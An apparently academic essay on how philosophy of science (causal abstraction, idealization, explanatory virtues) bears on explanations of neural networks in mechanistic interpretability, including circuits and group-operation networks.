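A generalization cannot always be narrowed to avoid its exceptions, because the question being asked may already cover them. In *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, Zhang (2026) holds that the explanatory context fixes the relevant range of background conditions, and that this range may not be narrowed afterwards to the cases observed. For example, if an economist explains the spread of wages by the minimum wage, the strictest version of Zhang's requirement is that a higher minimum wage must make a difference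 to that spread under all the labour-market conditions the question covers. Similarly, someone who asks why a model completes ordinary English sentences with the right name is also asking about quoted speech, unless they limit the question to Wang and colleagues' 15 templates.

### Swapping values between runs

Researchers can measure how far an explanation of a network is invariant. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat such an explanation as a simple algorithm and ask whether the network's parts affect one another as the algorithm's variables do. They begin with an alignment, which pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. They then perform interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, the base, while holding the aligned part at the value it had on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm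 and compare the two outputs.

Their example is a task with four shapes, each a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Work out whether the first pair matches (*Y*₁).
2. Work out whether the second pair matches (*Y*₂).
3. Answer "true" if *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the same, and "false" otherwise.

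In the base "pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square", only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source "square, pentagon, triangle, triangle", only the second pair matches. If the researcher moves *Y*₂ from the source to the base, the algorithm's answer becomes "true". The network's answer should change in the same way when the researcher moves the values of the neurons aligned with *Y*₂. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and the network passed every such test.

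Trained networks often pass only some of the tests. The share they pass is the interchange intervention accuracy. Let *N*(*b*, *s*) be the network's answer on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and let *A*(*b*, *s*) be the algorithm's answer after the same swap. For *n* pairs of inputs,

accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

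A hypothetical trained network answers all 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs correctly but handles the second pair in two ways. The neurons aligned with *Y*₂ detect two triangles or two pentagons, and a separate route detects two squares. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base input and a source input.

| Second pair in the source | Second pair in the base | Swaps | Do network and algorithm agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
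| Two squares | Anything else | 648 | No, because the swapped neurons don't register the match |
| No match | Two squares | 486 | No, because the separate route still reports a match |
| All other combinations | | 5,427 | Yes |

The network and the algorithm agree on 5,427 of the 6,561 swaps, or 82.7%. The algorithm matches the network's answers on all ordinary inputs, so testing those alone would have missed the disagreements. If the researcher leaves out every input whose second pair is two squares, 5,184 swaps remain, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Within that range, the algorithm correctly predicts what an intervention on *Y*₂ will do, even though it has exceptions elsewhere.

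The 82.7% needs a baseline. If the researcher had picked neurons that do nothing for the task, swapping their values would never change the answer. The algorithm predicts no change in 3,645 of the 6,561 cases, so these neurons would still score 55.6%. Counting only the 2,916 swaps for which the algorithm predicts a change is more informative. The network changes its answer on 1,944 of them, or 66.7%, while neurons that do nothing would score zero.

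Geiger and colleagues leave open which swaps to make, how to compare the outputs, and whether to report an average or a worst case. They suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs but not on others. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes an accuracy figure informative only alongside the set of swaps used to compute it. The alignment between the algorithm and the network also needs limits, because if it can be any function, almost any algorithm can be mapped onto a network.

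### Matching claims to evidence

Not all evidence about networks comes from interventions. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to determine which claims a study can support. Their example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

Correlational evidence would show that activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses, but not that the layer computes the refusal. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, just as air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the storm.

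Interventional evidence, such as the results of interchange interventions, would show that replacing those activations at this layer changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions. It wouldn't show that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, because another part might do the same job. It also wouldn't show that the result extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

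Counterfactual evidence concerns a single case. For example, it can show which change in a network's activations would have made it refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Extending that result to other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices, change the activations and see whether the model refuses. Claims stated in human terms are much harder to check. To test whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, the researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognizing harm.

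Many papers word their claims more strongly than this scheme allows. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the method behind each. The wording went beyond the evidence in 53.5% of claims, by one level in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%. In a typical two-level case, a paper says that a model "encodes" a property because a simple classifier can predict the property from the model's activations. The overall rate falls to 47.0% without the claims that were counted as overstated only because they used conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

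The count is rough because a language model did the coding under human supervision, seven models repeated it with only moderate agreement, and hedged claims counted the same as unhedged ones. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings were correct. For example, an author who writes "encodes" may mean only that the information is present and can be read out.

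### Interference and unusual details

When an intervention fails to have the expected effect, the cause may lie outside the mechanism or in its fine details. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, illustrates the difference with an equation that ecologists use for population growth:

d*n*/d*t* = *rn*(1 − *n*/*K*)

Here *n* is the number of animals, *K* is the largest number the habitat can sustain, and *r* is the growth rate per animal without competition for resources. The equation fails if hunters cull the population or a natural disaster strikes. Woodward's account can handle such cases, because when ecologists ask how the population would have grown if someone had added ten animals, they don't imagine an earthquake too.

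But a population well below *K* may also decline sharply without any outside disturbance, just because of where each animal happens to be. The second law of thermodynamics is a purer example. An ice cube in hot water almost always melts, but a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the molecules would make the ice grow and the water get hotter. Fenton-Glynn calls generalizations with exceptions like these "minutis rectis" laws, meaning that they hold if the details are right.

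These exceptions are a problem for Woodward. Adding ten animals necessarily changes where the animals are, and the definition of an intervention doesn't rule out the rare arrangements that lead to decline. Strictly speaking, ecologists can therefore say only that the population very probably would have followed the equation after the intervention, not that it *would* have. Fenton-Glynn accepts this and treats such laws as approximations to laws about probabilities.

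Both types of exception can occur in a network. A head that responds to quotation marks and disturbs the name mover would be outside interference. The 20 patternless failures may instead occur because those ordinary-looking prompts produce some of the few exact activations that lead the name mover to the wrong name. If so, no other head causes the failures, and the researcher can truthfully claim only that copying is very likely. The two squares in the imagined network are a more common case of this second type. Nothing interferes there either, but "the second pair matches" can take two internal forms, and only one of them involves the aligned neurons.

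Probabilities are a safer basis for claims in physics than in interpretability. Nobody knows how to arrange the molecules in a glass of hot water so that the ice will grow, but people can search for prompts that make a model misbehave, as jailbreak writers routinely do. A failure rate of 20 in 920 on a random sample is very weak evidence of how often the head will fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

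### Guarantees instead of samples

A mathematical guarantee can cover cases that nobody has sampled. Anani and colleagues provide one for the question of which parts belong to a circuit. They start with a set of example inputs and any method for finding circuits, and proceed as follows:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability *p*, and look for a circuit using the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times, and count how often the circuit includes each part.
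3. Certify a part as "in" if more than a share *τ* of the circuits include it, and as "out" if more than that share exclude it. Otherwise, make no decision.

Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples and repeats the whole procedure. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, every certified part will keep its status, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

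If *p* is 0.9 and *τ* is 0.95, for instance, *r* is 5. By the same formula, *p* has to exceed 0.993 to allow for 100 changed examples, so each search would use fewer than one example in 140. The method therefore protects against a few odd examples, but not against a switch to a new type of prompt.

The certified circuits still often transferred well. On image tasks they were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits, and on language tasks, including the indirect-object task, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. But the guarantee doesn't cover these experimental results, and it doesn't ensure that a certified circuit behaves like the model on any particular input. For example, a search method that always picked the same irrelevant head would get that head certified.

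Compact proofs guarantee a minimum level of performance for a model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every input would also prove its accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 allow 16.8 million inputs. An explanation can replace most of those runs. Suppose an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Researchers can then use the weights to calculate the smallest lead the largest number's score could have over the others, for a whole group of inputs at once.

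As a simplified example, suppose a model reads only two numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 4,096 possible inputs. Suppose also that a proof guarantees the right answer except when the numbers differ by exactly one, which happens for 126 inputs. The explanation can have these exceptions because the proof counts them all as errors, even though the model may get them right. The model's accuracy is therefore at least 3,970/4,096, or 96.9%.

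Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Their main difficulty was that small, unstructured errors add up. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right number 5 logits ahead, and each of ten unexplained parts could reduce that lead by up to 1. The unexplained parts may nearly always cancel out, but the proof has to cover the case where they all reduce the lead by the full amount, so it can't guarantee that the model chooses the right number.

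A successful proof covers every input in the stated range, including rare ones that a random sample would miss. But it needs an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and much harder to give for refusing harmful requests.

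## Must an explanation be true to explain?

On Woodward's account, a generalization with exceptions can still explain if it holds over some range. But many scientific explanations also contain statements that don't hold over any range. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by assuming that its molecules never attract or repel one another, although all molecules do. Similarly, interpretability researchers run a circuit by itself and replace the rest of the network with constants, although they know that the rest varies from one input to the next. Philosophers disagree about how such falsehoods can help explain anything.

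### Cartwright's argument

In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* (1980), Cartwright attacks the view that science explains an event by deducing it from true laws of nature that cover the case. Critics had usually complained that this view accepts too many explanations, such as explaining a storm by a falling barometer. Cartwright complains that it accepts too few:

1. On this view, a law explains a case only if it is true and covers that case.
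2. For most of the things science explains, the best available law holds only under special conditions.
3. Stated without those conditions, the law is false, and the scientists who use it know this.
4. Stated with them, it may be true, but it doesn't cover the cases where the conditions are not met.
5. So on this view, science cannot explain most of those cases.
6. But science does explain many of them.
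7. Therefore the view is wrong.

One of her examples is Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another:

sin *θ*₁ / sin *θ*₂ = *n*₂ / *n*₁

Here *θ*₁ is the angle at which the ray arrives and *θ*₂ the angle at which it continues, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The numbers *n*₁ and *n*₂ measure how much each material slows light. For example, a ray that enters water (1.33) from air (1.00) at 30 degrees continues at about 22 degrees.

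The optics textbook Cartwright cites states Snell's law without qualification on page 21. About 500 pages later, it says the law holds only for isotropic materials, whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In other materials, the ray generally splits in two. The law as stated on page 21 is therefore false for many of the transparent materials it covers. Restricting it to isotropic materials makes it true, but then it no longer applies to the rest. Adding "usually" would not help, because according to Cartwright most materials are not isotropic.

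Physicists still use the simple law to understand light in materials that are nearly isotropic, where the two rays stay close together and close to the predicted angle. Cartwright regards this as a decision about how to explain such cases. There may be good reasons for it, but the known laws do not require it.

Defenders of the older view reply that Snell's law stands in for an undiscovered true law that gives nearly the same angles. Cartwright answers that there may be no such law, since many details of nature may follow no law. Even if there is one, she argues, saying that an explanation exists does not provide it, and nobody can justify a conclusion with a law they can't state or test. Earman and Roberts hold that the laws of fundamental physics need no hedges. If they are right, Cartwright's argument does not apply to those laws, but it still covers Snell's law and most of biology and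 psychology.

Cartwright's first answer fails for neural networks, because the weights determine the network's output for every input, so a strict rule covers every case. Her second answer still works, because researchers who explain an output by citing three name mover heads are not deducing it from that rule, and most of them could not say how the deduction would go.

Cartwright's other main example shows that an explanation can be true even when no true law covers the case. She planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but their roots can't tolerate heat, and many of the plants died. She concluded that the heat had killed them, although there is no law that camellias die in hot, rich soil, and some thrive in it. Suppose that 62% of camellias die in exactly these conditions. Someone could know this figure without knowing that the heat explains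 why those plants died and the rich soil explains why the others survived.

But "these camellias died because the soil was hot" may be strictly true, so the example counts against requiring a covering law, not against requiring truth. Snell's law is a harder case for the truth requirement, because physicists use an equation they know is false of the material whose behavior they want to explain.

### How a falsehood can help

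The standard example in this debate is the ideal gas law, which physicists can derive from a false assumption. *Z* is a sum over all the states a gas can be in, weighted by how probable each state is at temperature *T*. If the *N* molecules don't interact, each can be anywhere in the volume *V* regardless of the others, so *Z* is proportional to *V* multiplied by itself *N* times:

*Z* = *V*ᴺ × *f*(*T*)ᴺ

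The pressure *P* depends on how quickly the logarithm of *Z* grows with the volume, which gives

*PV* = *NkT*

where *k* is a constant of nature. Without the false assumption, the result is a longer equation:

*PV* / *NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

*B* comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* from interactions among three, and so on. If *B* is −0.12 litres for a sample of gas, the pair term lowers the pressure by 0.5% when the gas fills 24 litres and by 10% when it fills 1.2 litres.

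Strevens holds that the false assumption marks a factor that makes no difference. By setting the interactions to zero, a physicist tells other physicists that they are irrelevant to how a thin, hot gas behaves. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes Strevens as calling the distorted factors "explanatory irrelevancies" and describes this as the standard way to justify idealizations. On this account, an idealization is legitimate only if the factor it distorts is irrelevant, so the gas law would not explain the pressure in the 1.2-litre container, where the interactions do matter.

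The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that falsehoods can exemplify features of the thing they describe. A paint card exemplifies a colour without resembling a wall in any other way, and an imaginary gas of non-interacting points displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases share. Elgin calls such assumptions "true enough" when their distance from the truth is negligible for the role they play. As Potochnik explains in *Idealization and Many Aims*, the assumption that molecules are non-interacting points is true enough for deriving the gas law, but would not be as the central claim of a theory about what gases are made of.

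Potochnik adds that it depends on what the explanation is for. Because people have limited minds and the world has countless interacting causes, scientists simplify the parts that don't interest them to bring out a pattern among those that do. On this view, they can distort even causes that make a difference, which Strevens's account does not permit.

Biologists, for example, often assume that a population is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene variant is. If they want to know what natural selection contributed to a trait, the assumption is acceptable even when drift had some influence, as long as drift did not overwhelm selection. If they want to know what drift contributed, the assumption removes what they are studying. If they want to know all the important influences, they have to find out whether drift was one of them.

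Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that idealizing assumptions help explain because they are false. Game theory explains cooperation among both governments and bacteria by assuming that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success. A biologist who replaced this assumption with the genetics of one species would describe that species more accurately but would no longer show what it has in common with governments. Potochnik also points out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available, which would be hard to understand if they wanted only to get as close to the truth as possible.

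### Do only the true parts count?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that falsehoods make explanations convenient and do nothing else for understanding. They support this with a test in three steps, which they apply to the gas law as follows:

1. Show that the idealization makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable. Assuming no interactions does both.
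2. Show that a more accurate version leads to the same conclusions with more work. The longer equation does, because its extra terms shrink towards zero as the volume grows.
3. Show that the idealization succeeded only where it agreed with the more accurate version. If the extra terms had not shrunk, the assumption would have wrongly marked the interactions as irrelevant.

They also argue that a falsehood does not gain any value as a source of understanding by helping people reach a truth. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they believe that gas particles form a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but nobody would call it a good scientific assumption.

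Sullivan and Khalifa also discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of agent live on a board, and each moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated. The model leaves out the cost of moving and the laws that enforced segregation in cities such as Baltimore. Researchers later built models from surveys of people's actual preferences and found that these preferences contribute to segregation. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the surveys, not Schelling's false assumptions, justify the claim about real cities. If the surveys had shown otherwise, Schelling's model would have shown only how segregation could arise.

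Their test faces two objections. The first is that scientists can't always replace the false assumption. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that physicists have ways to justify an idealization without fully reversing it. The second is that a model's true parts may not be separable from its false ones. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that idealizations interact and distort most features of the target at once, so nobody can credit the model's success to its accurate parts.

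Sullivan and Khalifa claim only to shift the burden of proof, and they succeed. They grant that people get no understanding from a model they can't read, but deny that readability has any value beyond convenience, whereas Potochnik counts it as part of what makes an explanation succeed. This remaining disagreement matters for whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but hardly at all for whether to trust a particular explanation, because both sides require the conclusion drawn from the idealization to be accurate enough about the real thing.

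That requirement is unusually easy to check for a network, because researchers can always run the whole network and compare it with the simplified version. Physicists can't do the same for a real gas, because they can't calculate every interaction in it.

### Stand-in models

The debate about idealization reached AI through a different kind of explanation. Companies use neural networks to make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and nobody can follow step by step how the network reaches them. Researchers often explain such a decision by building a simpler model that imitates the network. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one loan application, records the network's answer to each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those answers. The weights indicate which features, such as high debt, mattered most for applications similar to this one.

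Critics call the results rationalizations, since a person who rationalizes gives a plausible reason that wasn't the real one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations "must be wrong". The objection has three premises:

1. The stand-in does not compute what the network computes.
2. It sometimes gives a different answer from the network.
3. A stand-in with both defects provides little or no understanding of the network.

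The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The ideal gas law has both defects too. It calculates pressure as if molecules did not interact, and it is inaccurate at high pressures, yet people learn something about gases from it. According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), Fleisher argues that methods like LIME idealize in the same way, by simplifying, marking the features that make no difference, and focusing on one causal pattern in the network.

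This answers the claim that a stand-in can never explain, but it doesn't show that any particular stand-in does. Sullivan objects that Fleisher describes what these methods are meant to achieve without testing whether they achieve it. Her own example of a failed idealization is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers tracked nitrogen from roads for only 5 kilometres but tracked nitrogen from farms much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers had to revise the model.

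Sullivan proposes four questions for telling a successful idealization from a deceptive one:

1. What is the explanation for, and is that appropriate here?
2. Which practice of idealizing does it follow, and what justifies that practice?
3. Which standards does the practice set, and does the explanation pass a test based on them?
4. Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

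An explanation can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Suppose a network refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's gender. Advising the applicant to pay off some debt may be useful if doing so would reverse the decision. But if the bank presents the debt as the reason for the refusal, it hides the discrimination.

For the third question, Sullivan takes Strevens's account as a working assumption and turns it into rules that researchers could test. Let *b*(*x*) be the network's output for input *x*, and let *e*(*x*) be the stand-in's output.

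| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mapping | For every input *x*, *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) |
| Elimination | If *X* is all the features of an input, then *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every set *Y* of features that the stand-in treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t* |

The elimination rule has to cover every set of features because one feature may take over when another is removed. Suppose the network refuses an applicant if either the postcode or the employer is on a blacklist, and both are. Removing only one doesn't change the decision, but removing both reverses it, so they are relevant.

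Sullivan finds that current methods often fail to meet these rules. In one comparison, the best stand-in agreed with its network only about 85% of the time. Other researchers deliberately made LIME's explanations hide the feature that mattered most. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly. She suggests that several methods might do better together, since a trick that works on one may not work on another, although someone would then have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends stand-ins on the condition that researchers state their limits and check them by experiment. This condition is sensible, but it makes the defence depend on the experiments.

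### From stand-ins to circuits

A circuit differs from a stand-in model because it consists of the network's own parts. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, notes that simple stand-ins are models of models and contain no information about the algorithm inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside. LIME aims at most for behavioural faithfulness, while circuit researchers want both.

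The objection that a substitute works by an entirely different method from the original model does not apply to circuits as such. It applies partly to Anthropic's attribution graphs, in which researchers replace some of the model with a more readable substitute. The objection that an explanation does not perfectly match the model's behavior applies to all of these explanations, and so does Fleisher's reply that an imperfect match is compatible with understanding.

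But that reply defends only assumptions that researchers know to be false. Nobody who uses LIME believes that the network contains a simple weighted sum. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, mean literally that name mover heads copy names. If that claim were false, they would be mistaken, as would anyone who sincerely claimed that gas molecules never interact.

Sullivan's rules carry over with some changes. Circuit researchers already do something close to elimination, but they remove internal parts of the model rather than features of the input. The mapping and probability rules show how much an explanation's purpose matters. The indirect-object circuit produced the same name as GPT-2 small on about 98.8% of all prompts, which would satisfy a probability threshold of 98%. But the circuit reproduced few of the model's errors, so someone who wanted to know why the model makes them would have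 learned very little.

### Treating the rest of the network as constant

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads outside their circuit with averages. This in effect assumes that these heads contribute the same thing whichever names the sentence contains. The assumption is literally false, so it is an idealization. It is a good one if the variation it ignores makes no difference, but not if that variation has simply not been examined.

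Let *y*(*c*, *r*) be the logit difference when the circuit is in state *c* and the rest of the network in state *r*, and let *r̄* be the average state of the rest. The claim that the rest makes no difference could mean either of two things:

- For every prompt in the scope, *y*(*c*, *r*) is close to *y*(*c*, *r̄*).
- Averaged over the prompts, *y*(*c*, *r*) is close to the average of *y*(*c*, *r̄*).

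Suppose the whole model's logit differences on three prompts are 5, 3 and 1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3, so the second claim is true, but the first claim is false because the parts held constant account for all the variation between prompts.

The 87% faithfulness score supports only the claim about averages. Wang and colleagues examined the other heads as a group and found that their variation matters fairly little to GPT-2 small's average preference for the indirect object on these templates. Strevens could accept the idealization here, with some reluctance about the missing 13%. Physicists can make the error in the gas law as small as they like by thinning the gas, but nobody knows of a similar way to shrink the circuit's error.

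The same idealization fails for the question "Why does the model sometimes choose the wrong name?", because holding the other parts constant removes much of what causes the errors. The circuit reproduced most of the errors only after Zhang and colleagues let some of those parts vary again. On Potochnik's account, the circuit can still show how the model detects repeated names, just as assuming an infinite population can show how selection works. But using the circuit to explain the errors would be like studying drift by assuming an infinite population, which removes drift.

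The isolated circuit outperformed the whole model on sentences with a second "Mary", but that advantage disappears without the idealization. By Sullivan and Khalifa's test, the advantage was therefore clearly a product of the method, which had treated a relevant route as irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and so assumed nothing false about them. They did not explain what the MLPs contribute, which is an omission rather than an idealization.

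A small combined effect also doesn't prove that each ignored part is irrelevant. One head outside the circuit might raise the logit difference by 1 while another lowers it by 1, so holding both constant would leave it unchanged. To find such parts, researchers have to let them vary separately as well as together, on the prompts the explanation is supposed to cover. Until they do, the claim that these parts don't matter is a guess, even if researchers accurately report holding them constant.

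### Simplicity and fruitfulness

Experiments like these take time, so researchers often have to judge an explanation before all the experiments are done. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list explanatory virtues, which are properties they take to be reliable signs of truth. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
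|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the data already collected probable |
| Precision | Makes definite predictions that rule out many outcomes |
| Prior probability | Fits what people already had reason to believe |
| Descriptiveness and power | Accounts for single observations, actual or possible |
| Co-explanation and unification | Connects several observations, actual or possible, beyond accounting for each one |
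| Consistency | Contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Makes new data probable that nobody had when they devised it |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could turn out wrong |
| Being hard to vary | Cannot be improved by a small change |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks |

They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations. They judge that circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, co-explanation and lawfulness, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time.

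An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the data and *k*(*E*) is a measure of its complexity. The formula can be applied to the invented example of an attention head that fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, 80 of them with quoted speech. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome to which the explanation gives probability *p* costs it −log₂ *p* bits.

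- "The head copies the unrepeated name on 90% of prompts" costs 469 bits over the 1,000 outcomes.
- Saying instead that it never does so in quoted speech, and does so on 97.8% of other prompts, lowers the cost to 139 bits. The added phrase "except in quoted speech" takes fewer than 200 bits to write, even in ordinary computer text, so the change is worth making.
- Listing the 20 patternless failures would save the remaining 139 bits. But it takes about 136 bits to specify which 20 of the 920 prompts are on the list, even in the most compact code, so the list gains almost nothing.

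If two explanations fit the old results equally well, we have good reason to prefer the simpler one. The more complex one is more likely to fit only because someone wrote those results into it, and such an explanation is unlikely to predict new results.

The simplicity of an explanation is weak evidence that it describes the real mechanism. Nobody designed GPT-2 small to be economical, and its backup heads do work that other heads usually do already. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit was simpler than their main one but less complete. Feature absorption is an even clearer example, because the description becomes simpler while the label "starts with S" becomes less true.

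The verdict also depends on the measure of simplicity. An explanation with three heads that each follow complicated rules has fewer entities than one with ten heads that each do one simple thing, but it may take longer to write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length, rather than by the number of active features, solved several problems, including unwanted splitting of features. They acknowledge that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. Until it is settled, simplicity can't be a reliable sign of truth without further argument. For the general claim that the virtues indicate truth, they refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler.

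Fruitfulness is better evidence because an explanation can fail to predict new results, and nobody could have fitted it to those results in advance. But success with new data may show only that part of an explanation is right. The ideal gas law has predicted the behaviour of many gases that nobody had measured when physicists first stated it, even though it falsely assumes that molecules don't interact. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where planets would appear in the sky, even though it wrongly held that they circle the Earth.

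How strongly a correct prediction supports an explanation depends on the kind of new data it predicts. A LIME-style stand-in model might predict a network's answers to thousands of new loan applications without correctly describing any of the network's internal steps. Practical usefulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as a kind of fruitfulness, doesn't guarantee truth either. An engineer may stop an unwanted behaviour by deleting a feature labelled "deception", even if the deletion works only because it damages something else. A circuit explanation is better supported when it correctly predicts the result of an intervention nobody has tried, such as which name the model will output after a researcher reverses one head's signal. An explanation that gets many such predictions right has to be at least roughly correct about what that head does.

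## What if several explanations fit the same network?

Two explanations of how a network works can pass many of the same tests and still conflict. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and each published a different account of it.

### Combining shuffles

The network receives two shuffles of a set of cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Three cards can be shuffled in six ways, counting the one that leaves every card in place, and combining any two of these shuffles always gives one of the six. For example, swapping the first two of the cards A, B, C gives B, A, C, and then swapping the last two gives B, C, A, which is the same as moving the first card to the end. Swapping the last two first gives C, A, B instead, so the order of the shuffles matters. Mathematicians call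 the six shuffles, together with the rule for combining them, a group. Most of the experiments used five cards, which have 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn shuffles into matrices, which are square tables of numbers. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes it. An assignment of matrices to shuffles is a representation, written *ρ*, if multiplying two matrices always gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, a network that receives shuffles *a* and *b* does the following:

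1. It looks up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. It multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*), the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score tr(*ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*)⁻¹), where "tr" adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

When *c* is the right answer, the two matrices cancel out and the score is at its maximum. With three cards, the right answer scores 2, the two answers that are off by a rotation score −1, and the three that are off by a reflection score 0.

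The evidence looked strong. In the main five-card network, two representations accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights and for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activity that corresponded to *ρ*(*ab*) in the more important representation, the network did worse than guessing. Removing the parts their account did not need made no difference. But they did not explain how the hidden neurons multiply matrices, even though each neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero.

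Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the neurons sort shuffles into cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move a particular card to a particular place. In a three-card version of their example, one neuron helps to determine whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to the end. It adds two numbers:

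| Place | Number if the first shuffle moves the first card here | Number if the second shuffle moves the card here to the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −2 | 2 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the two places are the same, which is when the combined shuffle moves the first card to the end. A positive total therefore rules out every answer that moves the first card to the end. Since the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With enough neurons for other cards and places, the network can rule out every answer but one.

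Stander and colleagues had good evidence too. They trained 128 five-card networks and 100 six-card ones, and knowing the coset made the activity of over 99% of the neurons easier to predict. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They also changed the neurons so that negative totals became positive instead of zero. This reduced the networks' errors, as one would expect if each neuron could now do what had previously taken two. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For instance, they proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those from the matrices.

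### What both accounts had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. With three cards, the matrices move the corners of the triangle onto one another, just as the shuffles move the cards. In their account, each neuron deals with one pair of corners. Its numbers come from the matrices, which is why representations show up in the weights. But the neuron responds only to what a shuffle does to one corner, and all the shuffles in a coset do the same thing to that corner, so its numbers are also constant on cosets. Adding up the neurons' outputs for every pair of corners gives the right answer the highest score.

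This account also explained why the five-card networks learned one representation much more often than another, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. The more common one rearranges as few as 5 points, so it needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other rearranges at least 10 and needs 10² = 100.

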